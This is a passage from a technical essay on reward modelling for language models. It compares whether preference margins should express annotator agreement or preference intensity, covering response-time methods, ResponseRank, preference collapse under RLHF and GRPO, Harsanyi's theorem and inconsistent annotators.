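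That is a real improvement, but the problem was easy, with two features and options that take a moment to read. The target is also imperfect, because a model fitted to one person's choices recovers preference intensity multiplied by consistency. If some participants were more cautious than others, the "true" average gave the more cautious ones extra weight.

### When some people are more cautious

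The method assumes that all annotators share one boundary, which is hard to believe. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, participants' consistency varied sixfold, and differences in caution may account for part of that variation.

Echenique and colleagues prove that if boundaries vary, the estimate converges to the lowest one in the population. They describe the consequences as manageable when the boundaries are close together, but the weight is very sensitive to the boundary. Weak preferences are undercounted for people with higher boundaries, because careful people rarely give the quick answers that receive more weight. A weak preference counts for about 65 per cent of its true size if the person's boundary is 20 per cent higher than the estimate, and about 11 per cent if it is twice the estimate.

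This can reverse the ranking. Suppose the minority with the strong preference take more care over the question because it matters to them, so their boundary is 2 while the majority's is 1. Their estimated intensity shrinks from −4 to about −0.8. The population average is then about +0.45 instead of −0.5, so the method favours the majority's response.

People who click without reading cause the opposite problem. If 1 per cent of annotators picked whichever response appeared first, at time 0.1, their votes would move the average by 0.18 towards that response even if the boundary were correct. Randomising the order would cancel the shift but not the added noise. The clicks would also lower the estimated boundary, which would distort everyone else's weights. An annotator who learned that fast answers count for more could exploit the rule. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes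 change their speed to influence an observer.

Developers can estimate a separate boundary for each group they can observe, such as each type of task or annotation interface, but not for each person from one answer. Even when the boundary is known, drift is hard to compare between people, because the model measures it relative to each person's own noise and speed. Someone who goes through the same mental process twice as fast makes the same choices, but the model gives that person a drift 1.41 times as high, which the method would wrongly treat as a stronger preference.

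### Reading time

An annotator has to read two responses before choosing, and the recorded response time usually includes that reading. The two answers about gold and silver necklaces contained 409 words in total, which would take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The decision itself might take a few seconds.

Echenique and colleagues extend their method to include a delay that is the same for every answer. Even a small delay breaks the two-value formula for the boundary, because it adds a term that grows without limit as λ rises. A formula with three values of λ cancels this term and estimates the delay, which developers can then subtract. They leave open how to handle a delay that varies between answers, but suggest that developers could include response length as a feature, which would treat length as affecting the drift.

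Reading times vary with the pair, the annotator and how much the annotator skims. Annotators also form opinions as they read, so there may be no clear point where reading ends and deciding begins. An interface could reduce the problem by showing the responses first and starting the clock when the annotator asks for the voting buttons, but some annotators would already have decided by then.

### A loss that tolerates errors in timing

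Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the same model of decisions for a different purpose. They assume everyone shares one reward function and use response times to learn it from fewer comparisons. With a boundary of 1, the drift for a pair is the average vote divided by the average response time.

Most pairs have only one vote, so a second model must predict the average time for each pair. Let r be the drift that the reward model predicts, y the vote, T the observed time and t̂ the predicted average. The obvious loss is (y − r·t̂)². If t̂ is 10 per cent too high, this loss makes r about 9 per cent too low. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction based on a rough first estimate r̂, which developers can get from choices alone:

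(y − (T − t̂)·r̂ − r·t̂)².

The remaining error is proportional to the error in t̂ multiplied by the error in r̂. If both are 10 per cent too high, the final estimate is off by about 1 per cent.

For rewards that are linear in known features, the researchers prove that the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of the corrected estimate grows much more slowly. Their largest experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images generated from text. They took the true rewards from a scoring model and simulated both the choices and the response times. The corrected loss gave a lower error than either the naive loss or training on choices alone.

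This loss does not help with disagreement. For the weak majority and strong minority, the average vote is slightly positive and the average time is 0.79, so dividing the vote by the time gives a margin of about +0.09. Dividing by the average time cannot overturn a majority, because times are always positive. The method of Echenique and colleagues can overturn one because it weights each vote by its own time before averaging.

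### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes only that within a suitable group, such as one annotator's answers, a faster choice tends to mean a stronger preference. It does not model the decision process or compare response times between slow and fast readers.

For each group, the method puts the comparisons in order from the strongest to the weakest. Let Δ₁, Δ₂, …, Δₖ be the reward margins in that order, each in favour of the response that the annotator chose. The loss is the sum over j = 1, …, k of

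−log( e^Δⱼ / (e^Δⱼ + e^Δⱼ₊₁ + … + e^Δₖ + 1) ).

The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a margin of zero, which always ranks last. It penalises negative margins, so the model learns which response won as well as how strongly it was preferred. A group with a single comparison gives the ordinary loss, −log σ(Δ), so developers can mix timed and untimed data.

Suppose a group has two comparisons and both margins start at zero. The ordinary loss pushes each margin up with a gradient of magnitude 0.50. ResponseRank pushes the stronger preference's margin up with a gradient of magnitude 0.67 and the weaker preference's margin up with one of 0.17.

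The loss uses only the order of the response times, so it treats a choice made slightly faster than another the same as one made ten times as fast. It also fits the difference between two margins much as a Bradley–Terry model fits the difference between two scores. If one comparison always ranks above another, the loss keeps pushing their margins apart, however small the difference in strength. The sizes of the margins become informative only when many overlapping comparisons constrain one another. Ranking within each annotator's answers also can't put different people's intensities on a common scale.

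Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson distance correlation to test whether a reward model has learned how much items differ in utility. For random pairs of items, it correlates the absolute difference in true utility with the absolute difference in predicted score. A value of 1 means the distances are perfectly correlated, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about them. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the result. Neither does reversing their order, so the researchers also report accuracy.

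In simulations, small networks were trained on 50 comparisons in five groups, each with its own random speed. The next table gives the average distance correlation over 100 runs.

| How the simulated people behaved | Ordinary loss | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, times shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

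Response times clearly improved the results when they were informative and worsened them when shuffled. Ranking all the comparisons together, without accounting for each group's speed, gave only 0.33 to 0.42, which was worse than ignoring the times. The gain was smallest with the drift-diffusion model, the most realistic of the three, where accuracy rose only from 76.3 to 77.7 per cent. This is consistent with the wide spread of response times at any given intensity.

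Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the loss on four simulated control tasks, such as making a virtual robot run. They ranked comparisons by true preference strength, measured as the exact difference in reward between two stretches of behaviour. Developers never have this measure for human preferences. Without added noise, ResponseRank led to a higher final reward in three of the four tasks, but with only five runs per task, most differences were within the margin of error.

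### Three signals on human preference data

MultiPref records four graded votes per pair and how long each annotator spent on the comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues used this dataset to compare response time, stated strength and agreement as signals. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one randomly chosen vote per pair and repeated every experiment 30 times. The table gives average scores on RewardBench and its harder successor, RewardBench 2.

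| Signal used for ranking | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary loss) | 78.4% | 52.6% |
| Random order | 76.3% | 47.7% |
| Response time | 74.0% | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Agreement | 80.0% | 55.6% |

Response time did no better than a random order. One likely reason is that the recorded time covered the whole form, on which annotators also rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justified their choices. For a typical annotator, time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05, so length accounted for part of it. The result may not apply to a choice between two buttons that is timed on its own, but it suggests that developers can't infer strength from whatever timestamps their annotation software saves.

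Using stated strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.41). With only two grades of strength, the method could rank at most two comparisons together, and it left a third of the comparisons unpaired. Using agreement raised the score by 3.0 points and matched the performance of the ordinary loss with about 30 per cent fewer comparisons.

### Why agreement worked best

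The most useful signal of "strength" was annotator agreement, the quantity ResponseRank was meant to go beyond. This may be because agreement is a good proxy for intensity, since large differences in quality are usually obvious to everyone.

The agreement score also contained some intensity. Kaufmann and colleagues counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracted the votes for one response from the votes for the other, and divided by four. If all four annotators slightly prefer the version without a typo, the score is 0.5. If three clearly want an answer to the sensitive request and one clearly wants a refusal, the score is also 0.5. The score is therefore closer to an average grade than to an agreement rate, and it mixes intensity with agreement. Changing the value of a slight preference to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference to the results, which suggests that distinguishing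 slight from clear preferences was not the main source of the gain.

Another possibility is that agreement identifies reliable labels. The ordinary loss used one vote per pair, while the agreement signal drew on four. A pair that divides annotators gets a low rank, so a vote that may be a mistake or a minority view has less influence on training. Stated strength comes from the same person as the vote, so it can't show whether the other three annotators disagreed.

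The ranking loss evidently made better use of the extra votes than soft labels did. Kaufmann and colleagues tried two kinds of soft label built from those votes, which changed the RewardBench 2 score by +0.5 and −0.4 points, neither of them significant. Part of the ranking loss's advantage may come from preventing overfitting. On held-out MultiPref pairs, the ordinary loss scored 74.2 per cent after two passes through the data but 70.9 per cent after three, and even a random ranking raised the three-pass result to 72.2 per cent. But a random ranking lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.9 points, so the gain there depended on the information in the ranking.

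The score also ignored which response the sampled annotator chose. When three people preferred A and the one sampled preferred B, the training data recorded a fairly strong preference for B. A corrected version did slightly better on MultiPref and slightly worse on RewardBench 2. If agreement helped only by cleaning up labels, correcting the worst errors should have helped more, although such cases are rare.

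The benchmarks may also favour agreement. In most of RewardBench 2, a model scores by ranking a response known to be better above worse ones, regardless of the margin. Most of these questions have an answer that informed people would accept, so a model trained to emphasise consensus should do well on them. The gains were largest on safety, mathematics and Ties, which checks whether a model gives several equally good answers similar scores and ranks them all above wrong ones. Only Ties rewards well-proportioned margins, but it tests them on correct and incorrect answers rather than on strong and weak preferences.

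None of these results shows that ResponseRank recovered preference intensity from human data. Calculating the distance correlation requires true utilities, which MultiPref doesn't have. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest substituting the scores of a Bradley–Terry model trained on a much larger dataset. But if that dataset consists of pooled labels, the scores mainly reflect agreement, so a high correlation with them would mean that ResponseRank had learned how many people prefer each response.

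## What each kind of margin does when a model is optimised against it

Whether margins express agreement or intensity matters only if it changes what a language model writes, which depends on how developers use the scores. Best-of-N sampling uses only their order. If a language model is equally likely to write response A or response B, and A has the higher score, best-of-four sampling returns A 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), whether the margin is 0.01 or 10. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a language model to imitate this procedure, and its objective also uses only the order of the scores. With either method, agreement and intensity lead to different results only when they rank the candidates differently.

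### How a margin changes the odds

Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the margins too. The usual objective is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Here β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, not a person's consistency.

Raising the probability of a response y slightly changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. At the optimum this rate is the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would increase the objective. Subtracting the expression for B from the one for A then gives

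π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · e^(Δ/β).

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds by e^(Δ/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as an exponential tilt of the starting model. If the margin is the logit of the agreement rate p, the multiplier is (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). The table shows how often the trained model writes the leading response if the two responses started out equally likely.

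| Agreement rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1, a 70/30 vote produces 70/30 outputs, but at β = 0.1 the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the response that 30 per cent of people prefer almost disappears. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, and point out that it happens even if the reward model represents the vote perfectly.

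Real reward models are less accurate than that, which can make the problem worse. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on all of MultiPref's votes gave similar margins, about 0.7, to pairs that divided annotators and pairs they agreed on. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.7 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 1,100, so the language model would take one side of a divisive question almost every time.

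The result also depends on the starting model's odds. If the model refuses a request 99 times out of 100 and 70 per cent of people want an answer, training with β = 1 raises the share of answers from 1 per cent to only 2.3 per cent. With β = 0.1, the share rises to 98 per cent. Xiao and colleagues found that a Llama model's starting odds between two randomly generated responses were usually extreme, perhaps because long texts have much lower probabilities than short ones.

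They propose replacing the usual penalty with a reward for varied output, which makes each response's probability proportional to e^r. The language model then reproduces the vote shares regardless of its starting odds. The unmodified method made a small model write gibberish, so they applied it only to text that is reasonably likely under the starting model. The revised method reduced the mismatch between the language model's odds and the reward model's by 29 per cent for a Llama model and 41 per cent for a smaller one.

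This method needs agreement margins because they make e^Δ a ratio of votes. The result may not be desirable, however. If 70 per cent of users want an answer and the model answers at random 70 per cent of the time, 58 per cent of users get what they prefer (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas always answering would satisfy 70 per cent.

In the population where a majority weakly prefers A and a minority strongly prefers B, the two kinds of margin push the model in opposite directions. The last two columns show how often the trained model writes A, again from equal starting odds.

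| Margin expresses | Margin for A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | +0.07 | 51.7% | 66.5% |
| Average intensity | −0.5 | 37.8% | 0.7% |

At β = 0.1, a model trained on agreement writes A twice as often as B, while one trained on average intensity writes B 148 times as often as A. The formula depends only on Δ/β, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Developers can therefore tune β to correct scores that are all off by the same factor, but not scores whose unit varies from pair to pair, as it does when agreement margins are read as intensities.

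### When training rescales the rewards

The exponential formula describes the optimum for an unrestricted model, but practical training can end elsewhere. Under the formula, two responses with equal rewards should keep their starting odds relative to each other. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained toy language models, in which each word depends only on the previous one, with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest. At β = 0.02, 99.6 per cent of outputs were valid, but the models produced only a few different ones. A zero margin between two responses therefore does not guarantee that a language model will keep producing both.

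*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty can counteract but not remove. It suggests dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. If the rewards were vote shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the outputs would split 70 to 30 without any penalty.

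Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, removes much of the information in the margins. It samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with groups of two, the results are always +1 and −1, so only the sign of the margin matters. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the size of the margin in larger groups if the responses have only two different rewards.

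This undermines Zhang and colleagues' idea that small margins on divisive questions would stop a language model from serving a single perspective. If every response to a question either answers or refuses, GRPO pushes the model equally hard whether the margin is 0.07 or 7. Developers who want small margins to push the model less need to leave out the division by the standard deviation, a variant that Vojnovic and Yun also analyse.

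Relative sizes still matter when a group contains more than two scores. Suppose a group has one of each response to the sensitive request from the example with typos. The table shows GRPO's rescaled rewards when the scores equal average utility and when they are the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, assuming annotators compare every pair equally often.

| Response | Average utility | Pooled votes |
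|---|---|---|
| Clean answer | +1.34 | +1.41 |
| Answer with a typo | +0.45 | −0.15 |
| Clean refusal | −0.45 | +0.15 |
| Refusal with a typo | −1.34 | −1.41 |

Training with average utility makes both answers more likely. Training with pooled votes makes the clean refusal more likely and the answer with a typo less likely, although seven of the ten annotators prefer the one with the typo.

Without rescaling, small margins also slow training down. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores among responses the language model is likely to write. V is half the average squared margin between two such responses, so dividing every margin by ten divides V by 100 and multiplies this minimum time by about 4.6. A language model will learn little about divisive questions from a reward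 model that scores the competing answers almost equally, whether the people on one side care slightly or a great deal.

### Arguments for agreement

An agreement margin counts each person's vote equally, however strongly they state their views. Developers can test it on new votes, and they never have to decide whether one person's strong preference outweighs three people's weak ones. It also favours changes nobody objects to, such as correcting a typo. That makes everyone slightly better off, so giving it a large margin does no harm unless the correction competes with something more important.

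One objection to agreement margins is that counting annotators' votes equally doesn't give them equal influence on what the model writes. With a 70/30 vote and β = 0.1, the model gives the minority's preferred answer about once in 4,800 outputs. Supporters of agreement margins can reply that this is a fault of the optimisation, and that developers can raise β, try to match the vote shares or train a calibrated ensemble. All three remedies depend on knowing the vote shares.

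Agreement also protects against exaggeration, at least for a single pair. Suppose seven people slightly prefer A (+1 each) and three strongly prefer B (−3 each). The mean grade is −0.2, so B wins. If two of the seven claim a strong preference (+3), the mean becomes +0.2 and A wins. In a simple vote between two responses, nobody can gain by misreporting, because the most anyone can do to help their preferred response is vote for it.

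That protection weakens when a reward model learns from many pairs, because scores then follow average win rates. In the example with four responses, three of the people who want an answer could overturn the clean refusal's narrow lead by falsely voting that a refusal with a typo is better than a clean one. The clean refusal's win rate would fall from 53 to 43 per cent, below the 47 per cent for the answer with a typo. Paid annotators seldom know how developers will use their votes and have little reason to try this. Exaggeration and tactical voting are more plausible when the annotators are users who want the product to change.

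### Arguments for intensity

Intensity matters most when the people who lose care much more than those who gain. In the two-group population, choosing A gives 70 per cent of people a small benefit and harms each of the other 30 per cent four times as much. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility a minimal requirement for aligning a model with a diverse population, and a model optimised for agreement can fail to meet it.

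Choosing well under risk also requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. For example, an AI agent might have to choose between leaving a slow program alone and rewriting it, where rewriting makes the program faster nine times in ten but destroys the user's data one time in ten. Everyone prefers a faster program to the current one, and the current one to losing data, so a reward model trained on agreement might give both preferences a margin of 4. The expected reward for rewriting is then 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2 higher than for doing nothing. But if people consider the faster program better by 1 and data loss worse by 50, the difference is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, and the agent should leave the program alone.

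If margins express intensity, a few people with extreme preferences could decide the outcome. If 1 per cent of people prefer B by 100 and everyone else prefers A by 1, B has the higher average utility. Gölz and colleagues limit everyone's utilities to the same range, which prevents a tiny group from overruling almost everyone, but choosing that range is also an ethical decision. Average utility can also rise while some people lose a lot. In the sensitive request, answering raises the average by 2 but makes three people in ten worse off by 5 each.

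### Harsanyi and comparisons between people

The best-known argument for average utility comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Aouad and colleagues cite it to justify their target. Harsanyi considers lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, and makes three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries are consistent enough to follow from maximising the expected value of some utility function.
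- Society's preferences are consistent in the same way and treat everyone symmetrically.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Society must therefore rank options by the sum of people's utilities, up to a change of unit and zero point. With a fixed population, this is the same as ranking them by the average.

The theorem suits reinforcement learning in one respect, because a language model that samples its responses is a lottery over responses, and training maximises an expected reward. But annotators compare two definite texts. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their own utilities are defined over definite outcomes, while Harsanyi's are defined over lotteries. An annotator's grades or response times might show how much better they find one text than another without showing what risks they would take to get it. The economist Amartya Sen raised a related objection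 in the 1970s, that a utility function representing someone's choices between lotteries need not measure how well off that person is.

The theorem also doesn't supply a common scale. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices but gives them ten times the weight in the sum, so developers must fix each person's scale some other way. Gölz and colleagues mention two conventions from earlier work on voting. One sets each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0, and the other makes each person's utilities add up to 1.

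If there are only two responses, setting each person's best response to 1 and worst to 0 turns average utility into a vote count. Everyone's preference has a size of 1, so a 70/30 split gives a difference of 0.4 however strongly anyone feels. Giving each person one vote therefore also involves a judgement about how to compare people, because it treats everyone's preference on each pair as the same size.

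With more responses, the same convention preserves some information about strength. In the example with four responses, the annotators care five times as much about whether the model answers or refuses as about a typo. Each person's utilities range from 0 to 1, so the choice between answering and refusing accounts for 5/6 of that range and the typo for 1/6. Answering then raises the average utility by 0.33 (0.7 × 5/6 − 0.3 × 5/6), while a typo lowers it by 0.17. The answer with a typo correctly scores higher than the clean refusal, although everyone has the same total influence.

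This compromise appeals to developers who want to count preference strength but distrust comparisons between people. It also limits exaggeration, since overstating one preference shrinks the person's others. But it gives someone with nothing at stake as much influence as someone whose safety depends on the answer. Applying it across prompts would require many comparisons from each annotator, and an annotator's scale would change whenever developers added a response that the annotator liked or disliked more than all the others.

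### What happens when developers keep the disagreement

How researchers handle disagreement and rating scales can measurably change a trained model's behaviour. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five responses to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity. Raters disagreed about a response's qualities in about 85 per cent of cases. The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, varying how they prepared the toxicity ratings. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the trained models' outputs.

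| How the researchers prepared the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater per response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale | −0.198 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than taking the majority. Part of this may come from the amount of data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 responses, and requiring full agreement would have removed most of those. The two-point version also dropped neutral ratings. Comparing the average with the majority is more informative, because both methods give one rating per response. The average did much better and, unlike the majority, preserves some information about strength.

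These results support keeping the information in the ratings, but they don't show whether agreement or intensity is the better target. The evaluation measured reductions in toxicity, as scored by an AI judge, rather than how well the models served people who disagreed.

The choice of annotators also affected the models' toxicity. Men rated responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. The gap between keeping all ratings and taking the majority was more than twice as large, at 0.084. How ratings are combined can therefore matter more than who gives them, at least for this topic and these groups.

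### Votes with no preference behind them

Using either target assumes that annotators have preferences to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine their answers. In PRISM, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the nearly identical pairs they rated. In PluriHarms, one person rated the harm of instructions for disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

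Annotators without preferences can change the result of a vote if their answers lean one way. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators have a preference, and 55 per cent of those prefer A. The other 20 per cent have no preference, but the layout leads 70 per cent of them to choose B. A then gets exactly half the votes (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5).

Intensity margins can be distorted more than agreement margins. A person with no opinion can tick "much better", the strongest of three grades, as easily as "slightly better", and adding the grades then gives that person three times the influence. If everyone without a preference does this and everyone with a real one ticks "slightly better", the mean grade is −0.16, which favours B.

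Removing inconsistent annotators would make the resulting model stricter, because the more consistent half of annotators in PluriHarms rated content about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who will be inconsistent, so developers can't solve inconsistency by recruiting different people.

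Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't fully explain annotators' inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks. They also argue that adding parameters to a single noise model would not be enough, because a missing opinion and a judgement that depends on wording need different treatment. Repeating questions would miss some failures. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and both may apply their definitions consistently. Their disagreement would look like a difference in values, but clearer instructions might remove it.

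Forced choices can also make people look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses to a prompt on its own. Their example of a question with several acceptable answers is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957 or 1963. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79 per cent of prompts at least two responses won majority acceptance.

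That figure is less striking than it sounds, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more majority winners. The study does show that people often find several responses acceptable. Neither kind of margin can express this, because a margin is only the difference between two scores and can't show whether people who prefer A would also accept B.

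### Reporting two numbers

Developers could estimate the agreement rate and the average intensity separately, instead of forcing both into one margin, and then state a rule for combining them. A weighted sum is the simplest rule, but its result depends heavily on the units. In the two-group population, the margins are +0.07 for agreement and −0.5 for intensity, so A wins only if agreement gets at least 88 per cent of the weight. If the intensity scale were ten times smaller, 42 per cent would be enough.

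A threshold is easier to explain. For example, developers could follow average intensity unless more than 20 per cent of people strongly prefer the other response, in which case the language model offers both options or asks the user. Under this rule, the model would correct the typo. It would treat the sensitive request as divided, because 30 per cent of people strongly prefer a refusal. In the two-group population, it would choose B, because nobody strongly prefers A.

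The 20 per cent threshold is a value judgement, but an explicit one that users and regulators can dispute. The rule is harder to apply to new responses, because the best detector that Zhang and colleagues tested was only modestly better than chance at identifying divisive pairs. Annotators could also trigger the exception by calling every preference strong. Developers could limit this by giving each annotator a fixed number of "strong" labels, though someone deeply affected by many of the questions would run out.
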